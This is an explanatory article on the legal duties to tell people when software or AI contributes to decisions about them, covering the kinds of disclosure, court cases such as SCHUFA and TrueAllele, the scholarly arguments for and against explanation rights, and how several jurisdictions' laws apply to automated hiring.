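# Disclosure duties when AI systems contribute to consequential decisions about individuals

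## What can be disclosed, to whom, and where the duties come from

Disclosure duties for automated decisions are legal rules that require an organisation to tell people about the software it uses to make important decisions about them, such as whether they get a loan, keep a benefit or are convicted of a crime. Depending on the country and the kind of decision, a person may have a right to know that software was used, to hear the reasons for the result, to learn how the system reached it, or to have an expert test the program. Lawmakers wrote many of these rules long before today's artificial intelligence (AI), and the rules usually cover simple scoring programs as well as advanced ones.

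A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment rated her finances as too weak. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that scores consumers for other businesses. The woman, called CK in the court papers, went to the data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the score. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the company had told her too little. The company gave her no further information, and the dispute was still running in February 2025, when the European Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people in her position have a right to an explanation.

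Pennsylvania state police searched a bedroom and found a gun in a bag that also held Hunter Anderson's ID. Their laboratory detected DNA from several people on the gun but could not determine whether Anderson's matched. The police then turned to Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company that makes TrueAllele, a probabilistic genotyping program. It uses a statistical model to assess whether a person's DNA is part of a mixed or faint sample. TrueAllele produced a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion, meaning the DNA evidence was 11.5 trillion times more probable if Anderson had contributed to the sample than if an unrelated person had instead. This ratio is not the odds that Anderson had the gun, which also depend on the other evidence. Anderson pleaded guilty to illegal possession, received 78 months in prison, and kept the right to appeal over the DNA evidence. He argued that his lawyers should have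 had the program's source code, the human-readable instructions it is built from. Judge Bove (2026), writing for a federal appeals court, rejected that argument in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*.

### Four kinds of disclosure

CK wanted to understand a score, and Anderson wanted his experts to look for faults in a program. Laws and courts use many terms for what people like them can ask for, but nearly all of it falls into four categories.

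Notice means telling the person affected by a decision that an automated system is or was in use. A statement of reasons gives the main factors that led to the result in that person's case. An account of the decision's logic explains, in understandable terms, how the system turned that person's data into a result. Inspection lets the person's expert, a court or an auditor test the system by running it or reading its source code.

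| Kind of disclosure | What it lets a person do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Ask questions, object, look for a lawyer or request a human review | Show whether the result is right |
| Statement of reasons | Correct a wrong entry, or improve the record before applying again | Show how much each factor counted, or why it counted at all |
| Logic of the decision | See which data went in and argue that the system used them badly | Prove that the account is true |
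| Inspection | Find errors, and check the organisation's claims against the system itself | Help someone who has no expert, time or money |

Giving the reasons for a decision is different from explaining the logic of the system behind it. US credit rules require lenders to give reasons for a denial, and one official example is "age of automobile". A lender that rejects an applicant for this reason must say so, even if the applicant cannot see what a car's age has to do with repaying a loan. The lender need not explain the connection, so the applicant can receive an accurate reason without learning how the lender's system works. The example appears in guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page, but this did not repeal the statute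 and regulation that the circular interpreted.

An account of the logic also has a weakness, because the person has to take it on trust. The Vienna court in CK's case saw clear signs that the information Dun & Bradstreet had given her was wrong. The information showed that she had very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite. CK could spot the contradiction because she knew she had been refused, but a false account consistent with the refusal would have been much harder for her to detect.

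Inspection does not include the other three forms of disclosure either. The European Court of Justice held that a company does not explain a decision merely by handing over a complex formula, since most people could not make use of it. An expert might learn a great deal from the same formula. The right form of disclosure therefore depends on who receives it, and a law that provides for disclosure to experts may not help the affected person understand the decision.

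### Who holds the information

The organisation that uses an AI system to make or support a decision (the deployer) is often not the one that built the system (the developer). The affected person usually deals only with the deployer, but the developer often keeps the code, the record of changes and the test results.

In CK's case the phone operator was the deployer. It could tell her that she had failed a credit check, but Dun & Bradstreet held the method of calculation. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed that a trade secret protected the rest. The Austrian authority directed its order at Dun & Bradstreet, whereas the CFPB's circular put the burden on the deployer, here the lender. Under the circular, a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and failing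 to understand its own methods is no defence. On that reading, a lender has to get the information it needs from a developer before it uses the software.

The split is less clear in criminal cases. Cybergenetics both built TrueAllele and ran it for the police, using DNA profiles that the state laboratory had prepared from the biological material. Its analysts chose, among other things, how many people to assume had contributed to the mixture and how many times to run the program. An error could have come from the laboratory's work, the analysts' choices or the code, and no single organisation had the whole record.

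Much of the evidence that a system works also comes from its developer. The government's expert in Anderson's case was the founder of Cybergenetics. For the program's error rate, he relied in part on a 2014 study of DNA mixtures from 72 criminal cases, which he had conducted with Virginia's forensic science department. This explains why defendants want to run their own tests, though it does not make the study wrong. Anderson's lawyers got the algorithm, a log of changes to the code, and the chance to use a computer running TrueAllele with the profiles from the case and about 27,000 others, but the company withheld the source code.

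### Four legal traditions

The duties to disclose come from four bodies of law that grew up separately, and each dealt with a problem that existed before AI.

The FTC's *Prepared Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2003), given to a Senate committee, describes how US credit bureaus worked before the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. They recorded information about consumers on index cards, updated the cards irregularly and often kept them indefinitely. Some reports covered a person's character and way of life, as told by neighbours and friends. Bureaus' contracts barred lenders from showing reports to the people they described, and consumers who did learn of an error had no way to challenge it. The 1970 Act opened these files to some scrutiny. The U.S. Congress' *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976) then gave lenders thirty days from a completed application to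 tell the applicant the outcome, and entitled anyone who suffered an adverse action, meaning a refusal or worse terms, to a statement of the specific reasons. The CFPB's circular draws on a Senate report and later court rulings to explain the purposes of that duty. Lenders who knew they must explain their decisions would be less inclined to discriminate, and applicants could repair their credit or point out a mistake. Congress already had statistical scoring in mind, since the 1976 Act sets conditions on any "empirically derived credit system" that takes age into account. The Act also left people free to seek a lender's credit standards, but only through a lawsuit.

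European data protection law regulates the automation itself. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) traces the European rule on automated decisions to a French statute of 1978. The European Community adopted the idea in its 1995 Data Protection Directive, which gave people a qualified right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated evaluation of, for example, their creditworthiness or performance at work. Bygrave reads the European Commission's explanations as expressing fears that powerful institutions might judge people by their "data shadow" without involving them in the decision, and that officials might give too much weight to a computer's answer because it looked objective. The Directive also gave people a right to know the logic involved, and Bygrave concluded that an organisation must understand and document its own system to be able to answer their requests.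 The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016 to replace the Directive, keeps both rights and also requires organisations to tell people that such decision-making exists, even if they don't ask. Where the GDPR lets an organisation make fully automated decisions under a contract or with consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

A third source is due process, the constitutional principle that an American government may not take away a person's liberty or property without fair procedure. It binds public bodies but not private lenders. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court required officials to hold a hearing before stopping welfare payments. They had been offering one only afterwards, when a family might have nothing to live on. The recipient had to receive timely notice detailing the reasons, and had to be able to present arguments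 and confront adverse witnesses in front of the person making the decision. The state's wish to avoid extra cost and paperwork did not outweigh these protections. Unlike the reasons given in credit decisions, these reasons come before the harm and exist so that the person can argue back. The right to confront witnesses is hard to apply when the evidence against someone is a number from a program, because nobody can cross-examine a program in the ordinary way.

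The fourth duty comes from criminal law. John Brady and his companion Boblit were tried separately in Maryland for the same murder. Brady admitted taking part but testified that Boblit did the killing. When his lawyer asked to see Boblit's statements, prosecutors showed him several but withheld one in which Boblit admitted the killing. Brady learned of it only after one court had sentenced him to death and another had upheld his conviction. In *Brady v. Maryland*, Justice Douglas (1963) wrote that withholding favourable and material evidence from an accused who asks for it violates due process, whether or not the prosecutor acted in good faith. The aim was "avoidance of an unfair trial to the accused", not to punish society for a prosecutor's misdeeds. Lawyers now call such evidence Brady material. The problem in 1963 was that the state had far greater resources to investigate than the accused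 and kept what it found in its own files. The duty is harder to apply to software because, as Bove describes it, it covers evidence in the prosecution team's possession, and a program's source code may never leave the company that wrote it.

### Formulas, learned models and language models

Loan officers, welfare officials and prosecutors could, in principle, say what they had relied on. How much the user of a computer system can say depends heavily on the type of system.

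A fixed scoring formula is the easiest to explain. Its designers study past borrowers to see which facts correlated with default, and assign points to those facts. A hypothetical lender might give up to 30 points for time at the same address, up to 40 for the age of the applicant's oldest account, and 50 for a year without missed payments, which drops to 20 after one missed payment. The pass mark is 90. An applicant with 30, 35 and 20 points has 85 and is refused. The table of points shows that the missed payment lowered the score by 30 points and that the applicant would otherwise have passed with 115. Anyone with the table can therefore see the reason for the refusal and the logic behind it, and can check both by adding up the points.

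TrueAllele is much more complicated than the formula, but people also worked out its statistical method and wrote it down. An expert can therefore ask whether the method is sound and, separately, whether the code implements it correctly.

A machine-learned model is harder to explain. The developer supplies past cases and a training procedure, which sets what may be thousands or many millions of internal numbers. Factors can interact, so a missed payment may count heavily against one applicant and hardly at all against another, and no table assigns it a fixed number of points. A deployer that needs reasons will often use a second program to estimate which factors mattered most. Such explanations only approximate the model, as the CFPB warned in a footnote to its circular, and with more opaque models a lender may be unable to confirm that the approximation is accurate. The statement of reasons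 can therefore be wrong even if it is specific and readable. Source code also reveals less. It shows how the developer trained the model and how the program runs, but a particular result depends mostly on the learned numbers. An expert can usually learn more by running the model on many test cases.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are machine-learned models that generate text. An employer might give one a job description and a set of applications to rank. There is no fixed list of factors, because anything in an application may affect the ranking, including its phrasing or the applicant's name. The employer's instructions to the model also affect the ranking, so the employer, as the deployer, holds part of the explanation that the developer does not. The same application may also rank differently on a second run. If someone asks the model why it ranked an applicant low, it will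 generate more text by the same process, which will read like a reason but may not match what produced the ranking. An expert can test for a particular influence by changing one detail of an application, such as the name, running both versions many times and comparing the results. The test requires the deployer's exact instructions, the original application and the same version of the model, which the developer may have since replaced.

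## Should people be told? The arguments for and against

Lawyers and philosophers have argued for nearly twenty years about whether deployers owe people an explanation. They often treat three questions as one: whether to tell people that a system contributed to a decision, what else to tell them, and who should be able to test the system. Someone could consistently believe that everyone should be notified, that reasons help few people, and that only a regulator should examine the software.

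### A wrong record in a benefits file

A hypothetical agency pays a housing benefit to people who earn up to 2,000 euros a month. Maria earns 1,400. A data-matching error adds another woman's wages to her file, so it shows 2,600. The agency's program then stops her benefit. Whether she can find the mistake depends on what information the agency gives her.

| What Maria receives | Does it reveal the wrong record? |
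|---|---|
| Notice that a program was involved | No, though it may prompt her to ask questions |
| A statement of reasons: "income too high" | Perhaps. She may suspect an error, or assume she has misunderstood the limit |
| The same reason with the figure of 2,600, or a copy of her record | Yes, because she knows what she earns |
| The logic of the decision | Only if the account lists the data the program used about her |
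| A counterfactual explanation | It depends on which detail the explanation changes |
| The source code | No. The code is correct |
| The program's overall accuracy | No. A program that is right 99% of the time can be wrong about her |

A counterfactual explanation tells a person what differences in their data would have changed the result. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe how a program often produces one by searching for a version of the data that reverses the result but is otherwise as similar as possible. If the search changes Maria's income, the agency may tell her that she would have kept the benefit by earning 600 euros less, and she might cut her working hours unnecessarily. If the income limit is higher for larger households, the search may change the number of children instead, and the explanation would not mention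 income. Huang and Grote conclude that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in data.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) extends the criticism to other common explanation methods, which examine how a model responds when its inputs change slightly. Combined with common sense, these methods can show that the model is wrong about some case similar to a person's, but not that it is wrong about that person. A false entry in the person's data is much better evidence, because if correcting it would change the result, the deployer should, by its own standards, reverse the decision.

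A decision can also be wrong because of a faulty rule, even when the person's record is correct. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) describes an Australian program that looked for overpaid welfare by spreading each person's yearly income evenly across the year. If someone earned 26,000 dollars in six months of seasonal work and claimed benefits for the other six, the program would assume an income of 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including those in which the person earned nothing. A copy of the record would not expose this error, because the yearly total is correct. After campaigners publicised the averaging method, people could correct mistaken debts without a detailed account of their own cases.

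People therefore need to see their data to correct the facts, and need some account of the method to dispute the reasoning. Buijsman (2026) makes the same distinction in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, and argues that there is no good substitute for an explanation when people object to the reasoning.

### Catching mistakes and being heard

Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, argues that automated systems undermine the hearings that due process requires of American governments. A hearing protects people only if they know what to dispute and the official in charge is willing to find the computer wrong. Citron argues that notices say too little and that hearing officers tend to presume the computer is infallible. She also argues that programmers inevitably alter rules when they turn them into code, so the public never has a chance to comment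 on the rules that officials actually apply. She concludes that governments need new procedures for automated decisions.

Due process does not bind private companies, so a duty on lenders or employers needs another basis. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) propose an individual right, modelled on due process, to contest AI decisions such as those on loans and university admissions. They justify this right on the grounds that contesting decisions corrects errors, prevents or changes unjust outcomes, and makes decisions more predictable and consistent (quoted in *The explanation dialogues*, 2025).

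This argument is a strong reason to tell people. Maria cannot contest a decision she does not know about, and she is the person most likely to notice that the wages are not hers. The argument is less conclusive about what to tell her. Some legal scholars derive a full right to an explanation from the right to contest, but what a person needs for a successful challenge varies by case, and Maria needs her record more than an explanation of the model. Telling her more would not stop a hearing officer from trusting the computer too readily, so the agency would also have to instruct its officers to treat the program's output as possibly wrong.

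Buijsman cites the philosophers Meyerson and Mackenzie, who hold that people should have a chance to present their side even if this is not necessary to reach the right result. On their view, the agency should have heard Maria before it stopped her benefit, even if she had earned 2,600 euros. Evidence about error rates cannot settle whether they are right. If they are, the agency owes her notice early enough for her to respond, but not necessarily a technical explanation afterwards.

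### Planning one's life and speaking up for oneself

Vredenburgh gives the most developed philosophical argument for a right to an explanation. In outline:

1. People have a right when it protects a weighty and widespread interest against a threat, when other measures would protect that interest less well, and when the cost to others is tolerable.
2. People have such an interest in "informed self-advocacy". It covers having a say in the rules, planning around them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes.
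3. Opaque institutions, whether or not they use algorithms, threaten this interest.
4. Explanations are necessary to protect it, and their cost is tolerable.
5. People therefore have a right to explanations from powerful institutions that they cannot realistically avoid.

She has in mind a fairly general explanation that covers the main rules, the reasons for them, and what usually leads to the outcome the institution wants, such as borrowers repaying their loans. She does not require deployers to trace how the program calculated one person's result.

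The fourth premise is the easiest to doubt, and Vredenburgh tests it on the case of Kyle Behm. In 2012 and 2013 Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs, all involving personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. No employer had explained anything to Behm, so a piece of evidence might seem enough to bring a complaint without an explanation. Vredenburgh answers that most people in his position do not have a lawyer for a father and would not have seen what the score meant.

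Vredenburgh's answer is right about most applicants, but it supports a right to expert help at least as well as a right to an explanation. Someone who learned the rule and the employer's reasons for it might still not realise that the rule could be illegal. Vredenburgh partly addresses this problem by including free access to experts and advocates in the right, and she compares them to the caseworkers who help people through the welfare system.

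Cordasco and Véliz (2026), in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, doubt that self-advocacy can support a general right to explanations. They argue that a useful explanation must be true and open to independent checking. Where decision-makers are still discovering the right criteria, these requirements conflict with accuracy, so requiring detailed explanations would make decisions worse. They think people are sometimes owed such explanations anyway, but for reasons of legality, fairness or trust. Their objection is stronger in hiring, where employers are still learning what predicts good work, than in Maria's case, where legislators and officials set the income limit in advance and a correct decision is one that follows it.

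People also need different information to plan than to contest a decision. A rejected applicant who hears that one more internship would have led to an interview can try to get one. Huang and Grote distinguish this kind of advice, which assumes that the decision was right, from the information someone needs to have a past decision revoked. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen, 2022) raises a related concern that opaque algorithms in life-changing decisions make it harder for people to shape their own lives, because they cannot learn what led to a result. This is a good reason to publish rules before people apply, when they can still act on them.

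### What the decision-maker owes

The arguments so far depend on what people can do with information. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2025), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, look at the decision-maker's conduct instead. They argue that decision-makers owe people duties of consideration, which concern what they believe about a person and how they act. Using an automated system sometimes violates these duties, which counts heavily against using opaque systems.

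An agency that stops someone's income without taking care that its information is sound has treated her badly, even if she never finds out. The argument therefore applies even to people who would never read a notice or file an appeal. But it supports disclosure less directly, since an agency might meet much of its duty by understanding its system and checking its files, without telling Maria anything and leaving her to trust that it had done so.

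In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar argues that those who exercise governing power must do so in a way that people can widely know about and challenge. This supports publishing how an agency's system works, rather than explaining it only to people who have lost a benefit.

### Is an explanation the right remedy?

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, deny that most people have a right to an explanation in most cases. They consider explanations of individual decisions, explanations of whole systems, and explanations that would justify public decisions to citizens. In each case, they argue, the right is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to secure what its supporters want. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but consider such cases "too rare and scattered" to support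 something as weighty as a right.

Maria's case partly supports Karlan and Kugelberg's argument, since a copy of her record helps her more than an explanation would. The Australian averaging error does not, because people needed to know the method to see what was wrong. Buijsman adds that general information about a system's goals and performance may help people object to the system as a whole, but it does not help them challenge a mistake in one decision. It is also hard to know how rare these cases are, because an error that only an explanation would reveal goes uncounted when nobody receives one. Karlan and Kugelberg's argument is about explanations, and it gives no reason to withhold notice or to keep people from seeing their own records.

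Other critics think accuracy matters more than explanation, so a program that makes fewer mistakes than officials do should not be given up because nobody can explain it. Buijsman replies that when a person uses the program to make the final decision, the accuracy of that decision can differ from the program's. He cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with software. Recruiters whose software was 85% accurate did worse, and put in less effort, than those whose software was 75% accurate. The experiment does not show that explanations would fix this. Buijsman acknowledges that the usual explanation methods have made little or no difference in most tests, although explanations designed for a particular task have done better. He also accepts that an argument based on results cannot rule out an opaque system that still gives better results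 despite these problems.

### Human decision-makers are opaque too

Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics hold AI to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how well people can explain themselves. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reconstructs their argument in order to reject it:

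1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If so, the concern that these systems should be more transparent is mistaken.
3. The concern is therefore mistaken.

The original is more cautious than this, since Zerilli and colleagues call transparency an important goal and direct their criticism at some regulatory proposals.

People often explain their own decisions poorly, but you can ask an official a follow-up question. When Indiana automated its welfare eligibility process, people received denial notices whose only explanation was "failure to cooperate". State senator Vi Simpson, whom Vredenburgh quotes, recalled that claimants used to phone a caseworker to learn which form or signature was missing, but "now they don't have anyone to call."

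The second premise is weaker still. If officials explain their decisions badly, that may be a reason to demand more of officials, as the law already does in some areas. The U.S. Supreme Court required reasons from welfare officials in 1970, and Congress required them from lenders a few years later, so requiring them from a program too is not a double standard. Vredenburgh avoids the charge by applying her argument to any opaque institution. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a higher standard for algorithms in two kinds of situation.

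The charge is harder to answer in hiring. US discrimination law, as Vredenburgh describes it, makes employers justify a hiring practice when there is evidence of unfairness, not after every rejection. If a law required reasons only when software rejected someone, people rejected by a recruiter would know less about why. One possible defence of such a law is that many employers may buy the same test, so someone who fails it can lose all of those jobs at once, while a recruiter's prejudice affects one employer's vacancies.

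### The burden on the individual

In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Edwards and Veale support regulation but doubt that individual explanations are a good form of it. They fear that a right to an explanation may be a distraction or create a "transparency fallacy". A right to ask for information helps only people who know about it and have the time and skill to use the answer. Their follow-up, *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), points out that individual rights in privacy law have long put an unreasonable burden on the average person. In the announcement of a 2019 seminar at the University of Edinburgh, Edwards also asked whether individual remedies suit harms to groups or to society as a whole. For example, a person refused a loan cannot tell from one letter that the lender refuses most people from her neighbourhood.

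Edwards and Veale look instead to other parts of European data protection law, including certification schemes and the impact assessments that organisations carry out before they start risky processing. These would not have helped Maria much. An assessment might recommend better data matching, but it would not reveal that her file contains someone else's wages. She can spot that error in a minute if the agency sends her the figure.

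Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* observes that a challenge to one decision can also uncover systemic errors and save money in the long run. If Maria's complaint leads the agency to the matching error, the agency can search for everyone else affected. Kaminski and Urban want the right to contest that they propose to supplement regulation of whole systems. The objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on individual rights alone, and to send notices and reasons automatically so that people do not have to ask.

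### Gaming, cost and delay

Deployers often say that people will exploit the rules if they know them. Decision-making systems rely on proxies, facts that stand in for what the deployer wants to know. If people can change the proxy without changing the underlying fact, the system will make mistakes. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that this happens in fewer situations than deployers claim. They ask how closely the proxy is tied to what should determine the outcome, how easily people can change the proxy, and whether changing it would lead to a wrong decision.

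By these tests, Maria's agency risks little by publishing its income limit. Income should determine the outcome, and people who lower their real income to meet the limit are entitled to the benefit. A false declaration is fraud, and the agency can check for it whether or not it publishes the limit. Disclosure is riskier for a hiring program that counts certain words in a CV, because the words are only loosely tied to skill and anyone can add them. An agency that investigates only claims above 500 euros would also have good reason to keep that threshold secret, because people who knew it would claim 499 to avoid investigation.

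A real risk of gaming is a reason to withhold a particular threshold or proxy, but Maria could not game the system just by knowing that a program was involved and what income it recorded. Vredenburgh also suggests reducing the risk by telling people what tends to cause good outcomes rather than which proxies the system measures. Van den Boom (2025) takes a more radical position in *The right to game AI-systems*, defending gaming in welfare, health and insurance as a legitimate form of resistance. That may be persuasive when the rule is unjust, but people can also game a fair rule at the expense of others.

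Vredenburgh, who supports a right to explanation, acknowledges that cost creates a dilemma. General explanations are cheap but may be useless to the person who receives them, while personal explanations may help but cost too much. She replies that general rules are often enough to reveal a mistake, and that experts can help people apply them. She also notes that many laws, including US credit law, already require explanations. These laws show that organisations can bear the cost of explaining, but not that the explanations do much good. Providing experts for free would cost more, and Vredenburgh does not estimate how much.

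Citron argues that the usual US legal test for due process leads courts to misjudge these costs. Courts weigh the cost of an extra safeguard against its value, but working out a program's logic has a large fixed cost, while the value builds up over many cases. Suppose the work costs 200,000 dollars and each wrongly stopped benefit is worth 2,000 dollars. The cost seems excessive for a single hearing, but the work pays for itself once it has corrected a hundred decisions. Whether it will correct that many depends on how often the program is wrong, which officials may not know until someone has done the work.

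Delay is a concern mainly when the deployer must notify people before it acts. Waiting may be worthwhile before an agency stops a payment, since the recipient can keep receiving the money. Waiting is harder to defend when officials are distributing vaccines during an epidemic and every pause delays someone else's dose. The officials could send their reasons with the decision and hear complaints later.

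### Who should be able to test the system

Telling Maria more does not necessarily enable her to test anything. Huang and Grote point out that judging whether a model is reliable takes statistical and technical skill that ordinary people do not have. They think experts should do this work, developers and deployers should have to show that the system is reliable, and the public should receive assurance that it meets proper standards. Citron likewise proposes that "inquisitorial" quality control, in which officials investigate the system themselves, could replace part of what hearings used to do.

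Such tests usually measure how a system performs across many cases, so they can miss an error in a single file. Huang and Grote suggest letting affected people test the model themselves by trying their own changes a limited number of times. If Maria entered her real income and household details, the program would approve her. She would then know, without reading any code, that her file differed from what she had entered. The same tool would not have exposed the Australian error, because it would have averaged yearly income in the same way.

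Individuals cannot find some faults on their own. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a person has grounds to contest a decision if several equally well-supported models disagree about her case. Finding such disagreement requires building the other models, which takes technical skill and the deployer's data. Patterns across many people are just as hard to see from one case. Vredenburgh's free experts could look for these patterns by collecting complaints, and *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, a law review article, proposes that affected groups should have their own right to contest AI systems. Under both proposals, people acting for those affected would do the testing, which can include statistical audits.

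Trade secrecy is mostly an objection to this kind of access, since a deployer can give notice, and usually reasons, without revealing how a developer wrote its software. The objection matters most in criminal cases, where there is also more reason to let the affected person's own expert run the tests, because a defendant who had to rely on official quality control would be relying on the state that is prosecuting them. Such a test may also benefit people in other cases, since a fault in DNA software could affect every case in which a laboratory used the software. But the first defence team to look for a fault has to pay for the search, or persuade a court to pay, before anyone knows whether the fault exists.

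## Deciding whether the duty applies, and giving notice before the decision

An organisation must first work out whether the law requires it to tell people about its software. Most disclosure laws apply only when software plays a large enough part in a decision, and they set that threshold differently. The organisation usually makes this judgment itself. If it wrongly concludes that it owes no notice, the affected person is not told and has little reason to suspect a mistake.

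Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for one job, and software scores and ranks them. The recruiter could open any application, but she interviews the top ten people in the ranking and rejects the other 390 unread. Six laws could apply, depending on where this happens. The European Union has the GDPR and the AI Act of 2024, which sets duties according to how risky the use of an AI system is. The others are the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189, California's 2025 privacy rules on automated decision-making, and a 2024 amendment to Australia's Privacy Act.

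| Law | Applies from | Part the software must play | Does the law cover the 390? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | May 2018 | The decision rests "solely" on automated processing, or someone "draws strongly" on an automated score | Probably, because nobody considered their applications |
| AI Act, Article 26(11) | December 2027 | A listed high-risk system makes the decision or assists with it | Yes, along with the ten who got interviews |
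| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | February 2026 | No person has "meaningful" involvement in the decision | Probably, for the same reason as under the GDPR |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 | The output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome | Almost certainly, because the recruiter knew nothing else about them |
| California's privacy rules | 1 January 2027 | The output replaces human decision-making | Probably, if the employer is large enough for the rules to apply |
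| Australia's Privacy Act | 10 December 2026 | A program makes the decision, or does something "substantially and directly related" to making it | Yes, but the employer only has to describe the practice in its privacy policy |

Where the table has "probably", it applies the wording of the law to the example, and a court could disagree.

### Decisions that software makes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. If "solely" is read narrowly, the article would not cover most software, because a person usually takes the last step.

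The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which concerns the German credit bureau SCHUFA. A bank refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. According to the law firm TLT, SCHUFA argued that the bank was responsible for the decision and that calculating a score was not itself a decision. The European Court of Justice disagreed, holding that producing the score is an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract.

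The doubtful point in the SCHUFA case was whether a score could be a decision. Nobody disputed that refusing credit was serious enough or that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically, as the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) explains. The Court relied on the German court's description of how the bank used the scores, which was that it refused credit "in almost all cases" when the score was low. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that human involvement at the bank made no difference, because the staff nearly always followed the score.

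The Court also wanted to close a gap. If the bank alone had counted as making a decision, OQ could have demanded an account of the logic only from the bank, which did not have that information. SCHUFA, which had it, would have had no duty to disclose it to her. The ruling matters most when one company produces a score and another acts on it. CK later relied on the same right against Dun & Bradstreet, which had scored her for the phone operator.

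The ruling is hard to apply in practice because the Court did not say how often a lender must follow a score before it "draws strongly" on that score. A bank that refuses 95% of people with low scores is close to the facts of OQ's case, but one that refuses 60% may not be. An applicant sees only her own refusal, so she cannot work out the percentage.

The 390 job applicants have a simpler argument, since nobody looked at their applications. The employer could reply that the recruiter decided on all 400 when she drew a line under the tenth name, but she knew nothing about the people below it except their rank. The ten above the line are in a different position if she then read their applications and chose among them herself. Whether a person was really involved can therefore vary between applicants in the same round of hiring.

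Article 22 triggers a notice, but the Court also read it as a ban in principle that applies without anyone having to invoke it, as the law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains. An organisation can make the automated decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law allows it. In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need software to sift them. An employer with 400 would find that harder to argue, because a recruiter spending five minutes on each could read them all in about 33 hours.

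The European Commission proposed loosening this exception in November 2025. Under its text, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would have removed the obvious objection to the employer's ranking. The Council, which represents the member states, dropped the change from its compromise text early in 2026, according to the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi). The 2016 wording stands unless the Council and the European Parliament agree to change it.

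### Software that assists a person

Article 26(11) of the AI Act applies to systems that make decisions about people or assist in making them, so the duty to inform does not depend on whether the system or a person really decided. Even if the recruiter carefully read all 400 applications with the ranking beside her, the employer would have to inform every applicant that it was using the system.

The article covers only systems that the Act lists as high-risk. The list includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, assesses people's creditworthiness, or helps public authorities decide who gets benefits. A developer can take a listed system out of the high-risk category by showing that it does not materially influence decisions, for example because it only carries out a narrow procedural task. This exception does not apply to systems that profile people, which means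 evaluating them automatically on matters such as their performance at work. Software that ranks candidates on their likely performance therefore remains high-risk.

Employers do not have to give this notice yet. The requirement was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027, along with most of the other rules for listed systems.

Australia's amendment also covers decisions that software only helps to make. It applies when a program uses personal information and does something "substantially and directly related to making" a decision that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. A program whose ranking settles who gets an interview clearly meets this test, while one that only schedules the interviews probably does not.

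The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology whose output someone uses "to make, guide, or assist" a decision, but only if the output materially influences a consequential decision. To do so, the output must be a "non-de minimis factor" (more than trivial) and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking people or limiting the options. The law excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review. It treats ranking as a way to affect an outcome, which weakens any claim by an employer that its ranking only organises applications.

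### The reviewer who only approves

Adding a human reviewer can remove a decision from the scope of some of these laws without changing the result. Suppose the employer hears that unread rejections may count as automated decisions, and tells the recruiter to open each of the 390 applications and click "reject". If she finishes in an hour, she has spent about nine seconds on each person, but on paper a human has made every rejection.

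Under the European data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The recruiter has the authority but cannot consider all the relevant data in nine seconds.

The UK Act put a similar idea into statute. A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision depends on profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it lets ministers make regulations on which kinds of involvement qualify, so they could make the test stricter or looser.

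California's definition is more specific. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists its three conditions: the reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the power to decide differently as a result. The rules on automated decisions do not apply to a business whose reviewer meets all three, so its applicants get no notice under them. The employer can easily document the recruiter's training and authority, but it is much harder to check whether she analysed anything, and the applicants cannot see whether she did.

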